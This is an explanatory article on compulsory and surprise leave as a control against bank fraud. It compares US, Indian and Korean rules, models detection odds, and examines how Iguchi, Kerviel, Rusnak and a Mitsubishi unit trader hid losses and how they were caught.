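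Many small American banks have settled on one week without any regulator proposing it. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from *Two-week vacation requirement* (Milby, praBSA and colleagues, 2008), an online forum thread that ran until 2020, in which compliance staff, most of them using pseudonyms, compared their banks' policies. One compliance officer had moved in 2018 to a community bank with a two-week rule and wanted to change it. About half a dozen other institutions nearby required five working days, and the officer believed the longer rule put the bank at a disadvantage in hiring and raised its staff turnover. Another contributor, at a bank with a one-week policy, said that examiners rarely asked to see it and had never asked a follow-up question.

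In explaining the choice of five days, these people mention competitors, children's school holidays and low pay. Most had not worked out how long a fraud at their bank could go undetected. The officer who wanted to change the policy asked others for copies of theirs as "ammo for a board meeting". A contributor replied that the bank should instead start with a written assessment of the risk, have the board approve it and show it to the examiners in advance. That is much closer to what the advocates of discretion have in mind. According to an earlier part of the thread (Milby and wavewatcher, 2008), one bank did vary its rule by risk, cutting the requirement to five consecutive days but keeping the longer absence for staff who handled cash.

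A one-week rule also leaves less room for error than a two-week rule. A bank that required 40 hours' leave asked BankersOnline whether holidays could count. Its editors replied that, around a holiday weekend, this could reduce the real absence to two working days. Saturday, Sunday and a Monday holiday would use up three of the five days. A bank with a two-week rule could make the same mistake and still have the person away for most of a fortnight.

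Other posts in the thread suggest what a bank risks by being relaxed about leave. One contributor had worked at a bank that did not strictly follow its one-week policy, where an employee who had not had a day off in over a year stole $225,000 over 18 months. Another scanned the FDIC's enforcement orders and found that those about internal controls commonly mentioned vacation policies. A third recalled a comptroller who did everything himself. During his three-week holiday, his secretary tidied his office and found a notice that the state had raised a tax on loan documents some months earlier, from 10 to 15 cents per hundred dollars. Nobody else knew, and the bank had to work out which loans it had undercharged and pay the difference. Although this was an oversight rather than a theft, the contributor drew a useful lesson from it, which was that colleagues leave an awkward task for someone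 who is due back in a week, but usually have to do it themselves if the absence lasts two.

### Controls in place of leave

A bank that shortens the leave, or excuses someone from it, needs a compensating control that would find the same problems. The FSA suggested several in the later issue of Market Watch. One was to run monthly transaction checks every day, because the FSA was concerned about how long Société Générale's losses had gone undetected. A trader can arrange to be present for twelve month-ends a year, but not easily for every daily check, so daily checks remove the need for leave long enough to include a month-end.

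The FSA also told banks to look into large differences between the value of trades and the movement of margin, the cash that two firms pass back and forth as a trade gains or loses value. Suppose a trader's records show a $10 million gain on a contract that requires daily margin. The counterparty should have paid in about $10 million. If no money has arrived, the contract may not exist, and the bank can learn this while the trader is still at work. The check doesn't work for contracts that require no margin, so a dishonest trader would record her fictitious trades as contracts of that kind.

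American supervisors mention job rotation more than any other substitute, but it is harder than it sounds. A forum contributor asked how a rotated employee could do another job while cut off from the bank's computers for two weeks. Someone suggested sorting the mail, but another contributor replied that the mailroom staff at their bank also processed deposits and loan payments. A bank that relies on rotation has to find useful work that gives the person no access to records they might have falsified, and a small bank may have no such post.

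On 30 April 2020, when the pandemic had made travel impossible for many people and staff cover harder to arrange, a compliance officer asked the forum whether anyone was changing their leave requirements. The only reply came the next day from a bank that required one week and was keeping that rule. The bank's contributor added that the insurer covering a bank against theft by employees sometimes dictates how long staff must be away.

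## The case for absence without warning

C. L. Alvord, the New York teller, could enter his false charges before his two weeks' vacation because he knew when it would start. If the bank had sent him home one morning without notice, he would have had no chance to enter them. A thief who books August off in February has six months to prepare, and people who favour unannounced leave suspect that many careful thieves use that time as Alvord did.

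A New York bank employee's fictitious loans went unnoticed for years and came to light when the employee was unexpectedly absent through illness. Unannounced leave is an attempt to get the same effect deliberately.

### How much surprise adds

A simple model roughly illustrates the advantage, though it does not come from any regulator or study. Let *U* be the longest time, in days, that a scheme can run untouched before something surfaces, such as a customer's complaint or a failed confirmation. Let *L* be the length of the leave, in days, and *q* the chance that the stand-in notices what surfaces.

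If the wrongdoer knows when her leave starts, she renews the concealment just before it, so the chance of detection is *q* if *L* is at least *U* and zero otherwise.

If the leave comes without warning, it starts at a random point in her cycle of renewing the concealment. The time left before something surfaces is then equally likely to be anything from zero to *U* days. A leave of *L* days outlasts that time with probability *L*/*U*, or with certainty if *L* is at least *U*, so the chance of detection is *q* times the smaller of 1 and *L*/*U*.

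| Longest time the scheme can run untouched | 14 days' leave, date known | 14 days' leave, surprise | 3 days' leave, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | *q* | *q* | *q* |
| 10 days | *q* | *q* | 0.3*q* |
| 30 days | 0 | 0.47*q* | 0.1*q* |
| 180 days | 0 | 0.08*q* | 0.02*q* |

Surprise adds nothing against the hypothetical currency trader who had to replace her fictitious trade every second day. It helps most against schemes that run for somewhat longer than the leave, and helps less as schemes get slower. A trader can deliberately slow a scheme by using trades that start at a later date, as Jérôme Kerviel did at Société Générale.

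Small yearly chances add up, though. If the stand-in notices half of what surfaces, a surprise fortnight of leave has about a 23 per cent chance of exposing the 30-day scheme. If the bank repeats this every year for eight years, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of catching the scheme at least once is about 88 per cent, compared with zero for booked leave.

The model assumes that the wrongdoer leaves each renewal to the last moment. A more cautious wrongdoer could renew the 30-day scheme every 14 days, so that she always had at least 16 days left and a surprise fortnight away would never catch her. But she would have to make about twice as many false entries, giving the back office about twice as many chances to spot one. Some schemes also can't be renewed early. For example, a clerk who hides a shortage by altering monthly statements has to wait until the bank prints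 them.

Even a minute's notice may give a trader time to replace a fictitious trade, so the bank should block her log-on before telling her to go home.

### India's rule

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, first told banks in May 2011 to adopt mandatory leave and staff rotation. Four years later it found that banks were not carrying out the leave policy effectively, so its *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2015) set out two arrangements. Staff in sensitive positions, such as those in the treasury, banknote vaults, and teams that build or check risk models, were to take "say 10 working days" of leave in one spell each year. Each bank was also to order staff in posts it judged highly sensitive away from their desks without notice, for as many days as the bank chose.

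In July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India extended unannounced leave to all bank staff in sensitive positions. *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) requires banks to send these staff away every year for at least ten working days in a single spell, without prior notice, "thereby maintaining an element of surprise". The minimum is about as long as the American two-week standard. The circular also brought regional rural banks and co-operative banks under the requirement, and gave every bank six months to comply. Each bank lists its sensitive positions under a policy approved by its board.

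The Reserve Bank of India (2025) moved the rule for commercial banks into a consolidated set of directions that November, leaving the length of the leave and the lack of notice unchanged. While away, employees may not use any physical or electronic resource connected with their work, except the corporate email that all staff have. That exception has the same weakness as New York's, but a thief sent on leave without notice has no chance to brief anyone beforehand, and so at least has to improvise any explanation sent by email.

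India's current directions are strictest about exemptions. Auditors must report every breach of the leave policy, whatever the reason. They must also comprehensively examine the decisions and transactions of anyone who should have gone on leave and didn't, and document what they find. The Federal Reserve asks managers only to record each waiver and tell the auditors about it.

In a later document, the Reserve Bank of India (2026) tells private and foreign banks to have a board-approved policy on rotation and leave, and refers them to the 2025 directions for details. The policy may set minimum periods for staff at all levels.

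A single spell of leave each year becomes predictable. An employee who has been away in January can feel fairly safe until the following January, and one still waiting in early December knows that the order must come within days. A bank could fix this by sending a few people away twice a year. It is also hard to tell how well the rule works, because neither the circulars nor the directions give the number of frauds the leave has exposed.

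### Ordered leave in South Korea

South Korean banks send an employee home without warning and then audit the employee's work, including transactions, computer and office equipment. Banks usually do this with people who trade, deal in derivatives or handle cash, according to Song's *Woori Bank's Embezzlement Incident, First Measure is Strengthening 'Ordered Leave'*, a report for the newspaper Asia Economy. Because inspectors look for problems instead of waiting for them to surface, the leave can be much shorter than in India. Surprise still matters, because an employee with a day's notice could delete files or take forged papers home.

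By 2022 many banks were treating ordered leave as a formality. Song reports that sudden absences disrupted the work, so some banks told staff the dates in advance or let the leave overlap with summer holidays and training courses. Then two very large thefts came to light at banks that had not ordered the people responsible to take leave.

The first was at Woori Bank, one of the country's four largest commercial banks. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects Korean banks, found that an employee surnamed Jeon had stolen 69.7 billion won, which Yi (2022) converts to $53.2 million. Song's *Unauthorized Stock Withdrawal and Embezzlement of 70 Billion Won in Deposit* describes eight thefts between June 2012 and June 2020. Most of the stolen money came from the sale of Daewoo Electronics, and Woori was holding it for the company's creditors. Jeon forged seals and documents to get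 the withdrawals approved.

The Woori Bank employee who embezzled worked in the same department for ten years, and the bank never selected him for mandatory leave. Many of the department's duties were exempt. According to Asia Economy's *Bold Woori Bank Embezzlement Employee Forged Financial Services Commission Documents*, he forged an official document when he was due for a transfer, apparently to avoid a handover that could have exposed him.

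But the FSS found that Jeon was absent without leave from October 2019 to November 2020, while falsely claiming to be on secondment. The bank did not report the theft until April 2022. Since more than a year's absence did not expose him, a surprise fortnight with an ordinary stand-in probably would not have either. An inspector might have done better by asking the institutions that held the money to confirm the balances. The FSS noted that the bank's audits had not checked changes in the balances or whether the passbooks existed.

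The second theft was at Kyongnam (also spelled Gyeongnam) Bank, a regional bank. An employee surnamed Lee, who had handled property development loans for 15 years, took 298.8 billion won from 17 projects between May 2009 and July 2022. *BNK Kyongnam Bank Embezzlement Scandal* (Kim, 2023) puts that at $224 million. The total is so high because Lee stole from one project to repay another. Asia Economy's *Gyeongnam Bank Employee Embezzles a Total of 298.8 Billion Won Through 'Round-Robin'* quotes an FSS official's example, in which the thief takes 5 billion won from one project, then 6 billion from a second, uses 5 billion to repay the first and keeps the rest. The bank's net loss was 59.5 billion won. Prosecutors later charged Lee over 308.9 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeongnam Bank Caught for Embezzlement and Illegal Nominee Transactions*.

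This was lapping with building loans instead of customers' deposits, and it needed upkeep. The bank had never applied ordered leave to the job, but a short absence might easily have failed to expose the scheme anyway. Lee's last theft was in July 2022, and the case surfaced only in April 2023, when prosecutors asked the bank about his financial transactions, as Asia Economy reported. The scheme had apparently gone about nine months without another theft. The bank did not notify borrowers of loan payments or repayments, so they had little chance of noticing anything wrong. As at Woori, a search during his leave would have mattered more than the absence itself.

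### What the Korean regulator changed

The FSS already required its inspectors to use a checklist to verify that long-serving staff took ordered leave. Asia Economy's *There Was a Similar 'Woori Bank Embezzlement' Incident* reports that Jeon began stealing about two years after the FSS announced the checklist. So the regulator mainly needed to make banks do what they were already supposed to do.

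In November 2022 the FSS announced a plan, drawn up with the banks, to take full effect in April 2023. According to Song's *FSS Announces Internal Control Innovation Plan... Will Embezzlement Incidents Be Eradicated?*, the plan extended ordered leave, which had mainly covered branch jobs, to risky jobs at head office and to anyone who had spent more than two years in the same department or role. These employees must take the leave once a year, for one to three business days. Banks' systems are to restrict when anyone can register the leave, to keep it unannounced. The plan also limited long-serving staff to 5 per cent of those due for rotation, or fewer than 50 people.

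According to Asia Economy's *Operational Status of Internal Control Measures at 4 Major Commercial Banks*, the share of staff subject to ordered leave as of July 2023 ranged from 42.5 per cent at Hana Bank to 82 per cent at Woori among the four largest commercial banks, and was 61 per cent at Kyongnam. These figures don't show how many staff were actually sent on leave, whether they had warning, or how carefully anyone checked their work.

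The Kyongnam case exposed another loophole in the banks' model rules, which exempted jobs that needed a lot of expertise from the limits on long service. Asia Economy pointed out that these exemptions had also made the number of long-serving staff seem to fall. In October 2023 the FSS responded with a special form of ordered leave for exempt staff in corporate finance, foreign exchange and derivatives. Asia Economy's *FSS to Establish 'Control System for Exception Staff in Rotation Duty'* says these staff would also have to swap tasks and client companies within their departments. That December the FSS made internal control a separate category worth 15 per cent of a bank's evaluation, according to Asia Economy's *Due to Consecutive Accidents...Significant Increase in the Weight of 'Internal Control'*.

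Woori's penalty was 878 million won, little more than 1 per cent of what Jeon had taken. Kyongnam, by contrast, had to stop making new property-development loans for six months, as Asia Economy's *'KRW 300 Billion Embezzlement' Kyongnam Bank Faces 6-Month New PF Business Suspension* reported in November 2024.

Woori's wide coverage did not prevent another theft, which Daum News' *Woori Bank in hot seat over new 10 billion won embezzlement case* reported in June 2024. The state-owned Industrial Bank of Korea ordered its largest round of leave, covering 5,206 people, in 2025, after a scandal over 24 billion won of improper loans. Asia Economy's *Mandatory Leave Implemented at Headquarters and Branches on February 4* reports that the bank issues leave orders twice a year and had told all its branches who was on the list. If branch managers get such a list before the leave begins, they can tip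 off their staff, as some banks did before 2022.

More recently, Korea has tried to make senior people answer for controls of all kinds. Since January 2025 banks have had to give the FSS a "responsibilities map" showing which executive is responsible for each control. In January 2026 the Financial Services Commission announced in *Responsibilities Mapping to be Piloted for Large-sized Specialized Credit Finance Businesses* that larger savings banks and credit companies would try the system too. An executive named on the map has more reason to ask why a star employee never goes on ordered leave.

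### What surprise costs

A stand-in who arrives without a handover knows less about the job and may put a warning sign down to his own ignorance. Surprise can therefore lower *q*, the share of what surfaces that he notices. Suppose he would notice half after a proper briefing, but only 40 per cent without one. Booked leave would then have a 50 per cent chance of exposing the 10-day scheme, against 40 per cent for surprise leave. For the 30-day scheme, surprise leave would still be better, with a chance of about 19 per cent against zero. A briefing from a thief may be worse than none, however, because she can use it to tell the stand-in which queries to ignore.

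Sudden absences can also weaken other controls. Jeon first stole from Woori while his team leader was away, using a one-time password without authority. Song notes that many frauds at Korean banks began with employees sharing passwords for convenience or stealing them from supervisors. Staff whose manager is suddenly absent will be tempted to borrow the manager's password. A bank that uses unannounced leave should therefore give each stand-in separate access in advance, without revealing when they will need it.

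Two weeks at home without notice is a poor holiday for the employee, because the children are at school and it is too late to arrange a trip. If the bank deducts the days from annual leave, the employee may also have to cancel a planned family holiday. The bank could give the days on top of annual leave instead, but it would then lose about 4 per cent of each person's working year. Woori had 11,222 staff subject to ordered leave in July 2023. Giving each of them ten extra days off would lose the bank roughly 450 years of work a year, against about 135 for three days each. Korea's short leave therefore loses much less working time, but its effectiveness depends almost entirely on the quality of the search.

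Because of these drawbacks, managers are tempted to make exceptions, particularly for people whose work nobody else understands. Korea exempted specialists from its limits on long service and then had to devise a special ordered leave for them. India lets auditors follow up on the exceptions. This is probably better for a bank that truly cannot spare someone, because the employee can stay at work while somebody else examines the deals.

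## Does hiding losses require the trader to be present?

Forced leave can expose a fraud only if hiding it takes work that nobody else will do while the trader is away. Four large trading losses offer a test of how often that is true. Toshihide Iguchi of Daiwa Bank and Jérôme Kerviel of Société Générale hardly ever took time off, so their cases show what hiding the losses involved, but not what would have happened if they had been away. John Rusnak of Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, went on vacation without his fraud being discovered. At Petro-Diamond Singapore, an oil-trading company, managers began investigating a trader's deals while he was absent from work.

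### The monthly statement at Daiwa

Iguchi joined Daiwa's New York branch in 1976 and began running its short-term bond trading in 1984. He soon made a loss, which his lawyer later put at $200,000. To cover that loss and the ones that followed, he secretly sold bonds that Daiwa kept at Bankers Trust, another New York bank. Some of the bonds belonged to Daiwa's customers. *Dark secret of Mr 52* (Usborne, 1995) reports that he made about 30,000 illicit trades over 11 years and that $1.1 billion was missing by the end.

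Iguchi also ran the branch's settlement department, so he controlled the paperwork. Each month Bankers Trust sent a statement of what it held for Daiwa. It reached Iguchi first, and he disposed of it and forged a replacement on Bankers Trust stationery that still listed the missing bonds. The slips recording his secret sales also came to him. When customers were owed money on bonds he had sold, he had to find the money elsewhere.

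He almost never took more than two or three days off at a time, which his superiors saw as diligence. After he confessed, bank officials came to believe he had been terrified of what someone might find while he was away.

Someone had to be in the office to swap the statements, but only once a month. Iguchi could have taken two weeks' leave between statements if he had stopped selling bonds a few days beforehand, so that no slips arrived while he was away. The main danger would have been an unexpected request from a customer.

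If the bank had picked the fortnight at random, the leave would have been far riskier for him, because there was nearly an even chance that a statement would arrive while he was away. In the later years a stand-in would probably have spotted the shortfall, because by the end the true balance was about a quarter lower than the forged one.

The bank also has to take the person away from the work that lets them hide losses. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that examiners had warned Daiwa that Iguchi should not both trade and account for his trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Some Clues Missed,' Greenspan Says of Daiwa* (1995). In October 1993 Iguchi gave up trading and moved to settlements, where he received the statements, and he hid his losses for nearly two more years. Two weeks away from settlements would have done more to expose him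 than a permanent ban on trading.

Iguchi ended the scheme himself in 1995 by sending a letter of confession to Daiwa's headquarters in Osaka. Daiwa then asked Bankers Trust directly what it held and was told $3.5 billion, while Iguchi's forged statement showed $4.6 billion. Daiwa could have made the same check in any earlier year, even while Iguchi was at work.

### How long Kerviel's false trades could last

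Jérôme Kerviel knew when each kind of false entry would attract attention, because he had spent more than four years on the support side of Société Générale. He had worked in the middle office, whose staff check the details of traders' deals and pass them to the back office. The bank moved him to a trading desk in January 2005. His main job was to sell a type of option to investors and hedge it, which should have carried little risk. Instead, he bet billions of euros on the direction of share indexes, using futures (standard contracts traded on an exchange).

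The futures were real. To hide their risk, he entered fictitious trades of the same size in the opposite direction, so that his book looked balanced. Société Générale's internal report *Mission Green* (2008) counted 947 of them. That averages about three every two trading days from July 2005, when the first ones appeared, to January 2008, though he made most of his largest bets in the last year. He cancelled each fictitious trade before anyone confirmed or settled it, and replaced it with another.

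The inspectors also counted 115 entries in which he pretended to buy and sell the same thing at different prices. In March 2007, for instance, he recorded buying about 2.3 million shares in a solar-energy company at €63 and selling them at €53. The false loss of €22.7 million hid a real profit of about the same size. At least nine times, he hid profits with a provision, a manual correction to the value that the bank's computers had calculated.

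How long he could leave an entry alone depended on its type. The bank's inspectors described most of the checks, and the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, in its *Jugement* (2010), the decision that convicted Kerviel, described the daily one:

| What Kerviel entered | When staff would check it |
|---|---|
| A trade with a placeholder such as "pending", or nothing at all, where the counterparty's name should be | In the daily comparison of trading and back-office records |
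| A trade with another company in the Société Générale group | In the monthly reconciliation between the two companies |
| A trade with an outside firm that starts several weeks later | About five days before the start date, when the back office asks for confirmation |
| A provision | At the end of the month |

Of the 947 trades, 743 had a placeholder or a blank for a counterparty, although the inspectors thought a few of the blanks might be honest mistakes. Another 202 were with companies in the group, and only two named an outside bank. Most of his entries could therefore have prompted a question within days. If he had suddenly fallen ill in the middle of 2007, the middle office would soon have had many trades with no counterparty.

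With notice of leave, he could have switched to entries that lasted longer. On 12 December 2007 he entered eight forwards with Click Options, a subsidiary of the bank, which showed a false loss of nearly €1.5 billion and so hid a real profit of about the same amount. Because the trades were inside the group, they did not appear in the daily report on how much other firms might owe the bank. He kept Click Options as the counterparty until the turn of the year, almost three weeks later, which was long enough to cover a two-week leave.

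An even longer one came in the summer. The court noted that the bank did not make its usual month-end comparison of trading and accounting results at the end of January or July. One of Kerviel's provisions ran over the month-end, from 31 July to 1 August 2007, and another ran from 13 to 31 August. If a leave rule had let him choose his own fortnight, he would have had plenty of suitable dates.

### The questions he answered

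False entries also led to questions, which were harder to plan for. The market risk department raised 25 alerts involving Kerviel between July 2006 and the autumn of 2007, and the monthly comparison of trading and accounting results produced another 13 between March and October 2007. Many of these, though not all, were related to the fraud. Staff typically asked Kerviel for an explanation, accepted it or his correction, and did not pursue the matter. Seven times, he supported an explanation with a forged email.

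In early January 2008 Kerviel changed the counterparty on the eight forwards from Click Options to Baader, a small German broker. On 7 January the bank's risk staff saw a very large exposure to Baader. The next day an employee asked him about it. Kerviel replied that the trades represented some options he had handled late and that he owed the counterparty money. The employee later admitted not understanding this explanation. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and by the following day the risk staff considered the matter closed.

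Kerviel had been due to take a vacation at the end of the year but had postponed it. If he had been away on 8 January, the question would have gone to his manager or his stand-in. Neither could have found a genuine deal with Baader, because there wasn't one.

A stand-in would also have had a good chance of seeing the futures themselves, since Kerviel kept many of them in the same portfolio as his ordinary client business. The inspectors thought his manager would have discovered the fraud by regularly looking through the database of the day's trades. A colleague doing Kerviel's job for two weeks would also have needed that database.

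But a colleague can be responsible for a book without checking it properly. Kerviel's immediate manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not fill the post until April. Until then, the most senior trader on the desk signed off most of its monthly results without checking them effectively, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main book. By the end of March, his hidden position had reached about €5.5 billion. A stand-in who only looked after clients for two weeks might also have missed it.

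### Four requests to take a holiday

Kerviel took four days off in August 2007, according to a Société Générale statement quoted in *The Real Failure of Controls at Societe Generale*, a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism. The blog's editor pointed out that the days might not have been consecutive. The timing suited Kerviel because he was closing his first very large position that month. Market risk staff raised ten of their alerts in August, but the short absence did not expose him.

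The manager two levels above Kerviel noticed that he avoided leave and raised it formally four times, in February and November 2007 and in Kerviel's annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted the explanation. The excuse was shrewd because a decent manager does not like to argue with a grieving employee about holidays. If a fixed rule had required the leave, the manager would not have had to argue for it.

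Kerviel himself said that his four days' holiday in 2007 should have alerted management, because a trader who takes no holidays doesn't want to leave his book to someone else. *Le Monde* published a transcript of his questioning by prosecutors on 29 January 2008, and BusinessWeek confirmed it independently, according to *Jerome Kerviel in his own words*. The remarks about holidays come from a passage that a reader copied in French into the comments on Naked Capitalism.

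The bank's inspectors gave less weight to his reluctance to take leave. They included it "to a lesser extent" among the warnings that his managers had missed, after others such as implausible profits, unusual cash flows and letters from a futures exchange. It is not among their five main reasons why his managers failed to detect the fraud.

Both accounts deserve some suspicion, because Kerviel had an interest in spreading the blame and the inspectors worked for the bank. But the inspectors were probably right about leave as a warning sign, since many honest traders dislike being away from the markets. Kerviel's profits were a much stronger reason to investigate than a few missed holidays. He declared €25 million in 2007 from trading with the bank's own money, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million of it to the legitimate strategy that was supposed to have produced it.

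Taking little leave can be a warning sign, but managers can also use leave as a test. Kerviel's manager could have sent him home and asked a colleague to run the book without suspecting anything. The bank's inspectors ranked the warning signs that his managers had ignored, but did not estimate what an enforced absence would have revealed. When the bank later screened its other traders for similar frauds, its criteria included low levels of leave.

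In *Take a break or go broke*, Goldfarb (2008) argued that Kerviel's frauds would probably have come to light if he had been away, and attributed the whole €4.9 billion loss to his extra days at work. The detection claim is plausible but too confident, given how long some of the entries could last. The cost claim is stronger than Goldfarb showed, because at the end of 2007 Kerviel's hidden bets had made the bank a profit of about €1.5 billion and his hidden positions on share indexes were back to zero. The loss came from a new €49 billion position that he built between 2 and 18 January 2008, which cost €6.4 billion to unwind.

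If an absence had exposed Jérôme Kerviel in December 2007, Société Générale would have had an embarrassing fraud and a large profit. If he had instead spent the first two weeks of January on leave, without access to the bank's systems, he could not have built most of his position in those weeks, though he might have built it after his return. A trader who is really away cannot place new bets, even if the stand-in notices nothing.

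### Could his assistant have covered for him?

A trading assistant made almost 15 per cent of the false entries in the Kerviel case. The assistant was a middle-office employee who recorded Kerviel's deals and did the first checks on his results. The assistant also entered seven provisions of more than €50 million each, although provisions were usually no more than a few hundred thousand euros.

In July 2007 another employee asked the assistant about a discrepancy, and the assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his explanation unchanged. On 31 December the assistant sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a valuation of €1,464,129,513. This was within about 2 per cent of the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated, and they thought nobody could have arrived at the figure without knowing about the fictitious trades.

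The inspectors called these things signs of collusion and left the courts to decide. They could not question the assistant about them because the criminal investigation was under way. Kerviel was the only defendant at the trial in 2010, and the Cour de cassation (2021), one of France's highest courts, recorded that his criminal conviction is final. It would be wrong to assume that the assistant knowingly took part.

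An assistant who simply follows instructions, though, may be as useful to a trader on leave as one who knowingly helps with the fraud. Kerviel could have telephoned each morning with a list of entries to cancel and replace, and the assistant had the access to make the changes. Other departments usually took their questions about the desk to the assistant first. The assistant worked outside the trading department, so the answers also sounded more independent than the same answers from Kerviel.

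With the assistant's help, the scheme could probably have survived a fortnight's leave that Kerviel had planned for. But Kerviel answered requests for proof by forging emails, which a merely obedient assistant would presumably have refused to do. The assistant also could not have stopped a stand-in trader from looking through the portfolio. A bank could prevent this kind of help by sending the trader and the assistant away in the same fortnight, although it would need two stand-ins who could do the work without asking either of them for help.

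### The check that caught him

Société Générale discovered the fraud through a routine calculation while Kerviel was at work. Regulators require banks to hold capital in case the firms they trade with fail to pay. In mid-January 2008 the accounting staff were working out how much capital the bank needed for its positions at the end of December. They used data received on 8 January, the day before Kerviel cancelled the eight forwards with Baader, so the data still included the trades after they had disappeared from his book.

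According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the forwards had a total face value of €80 billion and required €2.4 billion of capital. On 15 January the accountants asked about them. This time Kerviel could not end the questions by cancelling anything. He sent explanations that the accountants did not understand, so they called him to a meeting on the 17th. There he learned that the capital charge was high because the bank had no agreement to collect security from Baader. He then claimed that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, for which the charge would be much lower.

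On 18 January he produced a forged confirmation from Deutsche Bank. The manager who had accepted his excuses about leave asked the Deutsche Bank trader named on it, who said he had done none of the deals. Within two days Société Générale had found the €49 billion position.

Kerviel's presence slowed the investigation, but only for a few days once the accountants refused to accept answers they couldn't understand. The risk staff had dropped much the same question a week earlier. If they had called Baader on 8 January, they could have caught Kerviel before he built most of the €49 billion position, whether or not he was at his desk.

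### Rusnak's working vacations

John Rusnak had apparently kept a fraud going alone and from a distance several years before Naked Capitalism called this almost impossible. He traded currencies for Allfirst, an American subsidiary of Allied Irish Banks, and hid losses that reached $691 million by February 2002. The banks' boards commissioned an investigation led by Eugene Ludwig, a former head of the agency that supervises national banks in America. It produced Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002), often known as the Ludwig report.

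Rusnak's main trick used pairs of fictitious options. To take an invented figure, he might record that he had sold an option to a bank in Tokyo for $10 million and bought another from the same bank for the same price. The payments cancelled out, so nobody expected any cash to move. The option he had supposedly sold expired the same day and disappeared from the books. The one he had supposedly bought lasted about a month, and Allfirst's accounts showed it as an asset worth $10 million, which hid $10 million of losses. When it expired, he replaced it with another.

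This part of the scheme needed attention only about once a month, so Rusnak could have taken an ordinary two-week vacation between replacements. The fictitious options also needed little upkeep because a back-office employee did not ask the Asian banks to confirm them. Rusnak had apparently argued that confirmation was unnecessary when no cash changed hands, and the calls would have had to be made in the middle of the night in the United States.

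Rusnak did have daily work to do to hide his losses, however. Allfirst limited his trading based on an estimate of how much he could lose under normal conditions. The employee who calculated it used a spreadsheet that took figures from Rusnak's own computer, including a list of deals he claimed to have done late in the day. He put invented deals on the list to make his risk look smaller. In a sample of 58 days over three months, the list included invented deals on 52. Without them, his estimated risk would often have jumped, and a supervisor might have asked why. But he sometimes left the same false figure in place for three days running, and nobody noticed.

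Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his computer while he was on vacation. He also traded from home and at night, without proper monitoring. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz concluded that this defeated the purpose of the two-week rule. Rusnak's leave records would have looked normal to anyone checking his compliance. The Federal Reserve had told banks to cut off remote access in guidance issued in 1996, before Rusnak's fraud is thought to have begun.

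When away from the desk, Rusnak also sometimes contacted a colleague about his own trading. The colleague, a currency trader who sat next to him, denied knowing of anything improper, and the investigators found no proof that anyone else in the department knew of the fraud. As at Société Générale, the help an absent trader needs can look like an ordinary favour.

Restricting some of Rusnak's trading did not expose him either. In April 1999, after complaints about how he used certain brokerage accounts, Allfirst's treasurer temporarily barred him from them. Rusnak stayed at his desk with access to the bank's systems, so he could still replace his fictitious options and answer questions, and he was soon using the accounts again. A ban on making new deals is therefore a much weaker test than a ban on all access to the book.

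If Allfirst had cut Rusnak off completely for two weeks, the jump in the risk figures he had been falsifying could have exposed him, but only if someone had acted on it. The options might well have gone undetected unless some of them expired during those two weeks. A determined stand-in could have found them by asking why the Asian banks never exercised valuable options that were due to expire that day. Rusnak's hidden losses were about $90 million at the end of 1999 and $301 million a year later, so exposure during the summer of 2000 would have prevented more than half of the eventual loss.

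A back-office supervisor eventually caught Rusnak by insisting on confirmations. In December 2001 the supervisor saw two option trades without confirmations and told the employee responsible to obtain them. At the end of January he found that the employee had not done so. The employee then called the Asian banks, which either had no record of the trades or did not deal in such options. The next day Rusnak produced 12 written confirmations, which he had forged on his computer and stored in a file called "fake docs". The back office thought they looked odd and wanted to check by telephone. Rusnak lost his temper and threatened to resign, then apologised and promised to supply a broker's number over the weekend. He did not supply it, and he did not come to work on Monday.

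Like Kerviel, Rusnak used his presence to argue, delay and supply false evidence. He could have done most of this by telephone and email while on leave, and threatening to resign would probably have worked about as well that way.

### An absence in Singapore

The trading loss at Petro-Diamond Singapore, a subsidiary of the Japanese trading group Mitsubishi, comes closest to a modern case in which absence helped to expose hidden losses. Mitsubishi announced in September 2019 that a trader at the subsidiary had lost about $320 million on unauthorised oil contracts. According to Bloomberg's *Rogue oil trader causes US$320M loss at Mitsubishi unit*, the company said that he had been making the trades since January and had altered data in its risk system to make the trades look like hedges for customers. He denied wrongdoing through a lawyer, according to The Jakarta Post's *Mitsubishi to shut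 Singapore oil trading unit after unauthorised losses* (2019). The final cost was about $314 million before tax, and Mitsubishi decided to close the unit.

Mitsubishi reportedly said that the contracts had been losing large sums since July, when the oil price began to fall, and that the unit started investigating them in mid-August, when the trader was absent from work. The Edge Singapore also reported the losses and the absence. Neither said that the absence led to the discovery, or that he was on compulsory leave. He may have been on holiday or ill.

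The trader's absence could still have mattered. A genuine hedge that loses $10 million should be matched by a customer deal that has gained about $10 million. When the supposed hedges began to lose heavily, someone would naturally have looked for the matching customer deals. If the trader had been there, he could have offered an explanation. Because he was away, a colleague had to look at the records, and Mitsubishi says no such deals existed.

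But the falling oil price would probably have led to the same search soon, since the company had to find out why it was losing so much money. At most, the case shows that absence may have brought the discovery forward. The loss of more than $300 million was much larger than those in the earlier bank cases, such as that of the New York employee whose illness exposed her fictitious loans, but the evidence that absence led to the discovery is weaker.

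### What an absent trader can still do

These cases suggest that hiding losses consists of several different jobs, and that few of them require a particular person to be in a particular room:

| The job | Can the trader do it from elsewhere? | Can someone else do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing false trades before anyone checks them | Yes, with access to the bank's systems | Yes, if they can enter trades |
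| Supplying false figures for a daily risk report | Yes, if the trader's computer feeds the report | Yes, if they know which figures to change |
| Intercepting and forging paper statements | No | Yes, if they open the post |
| Answering questions about odd trades | Often, by telephone or email | Yes, until someone asks for proof |
| Keeping a stand-in from examining the book | Only by persuasion | A supervisor could, by choosing a lazy or friendly stand-in |

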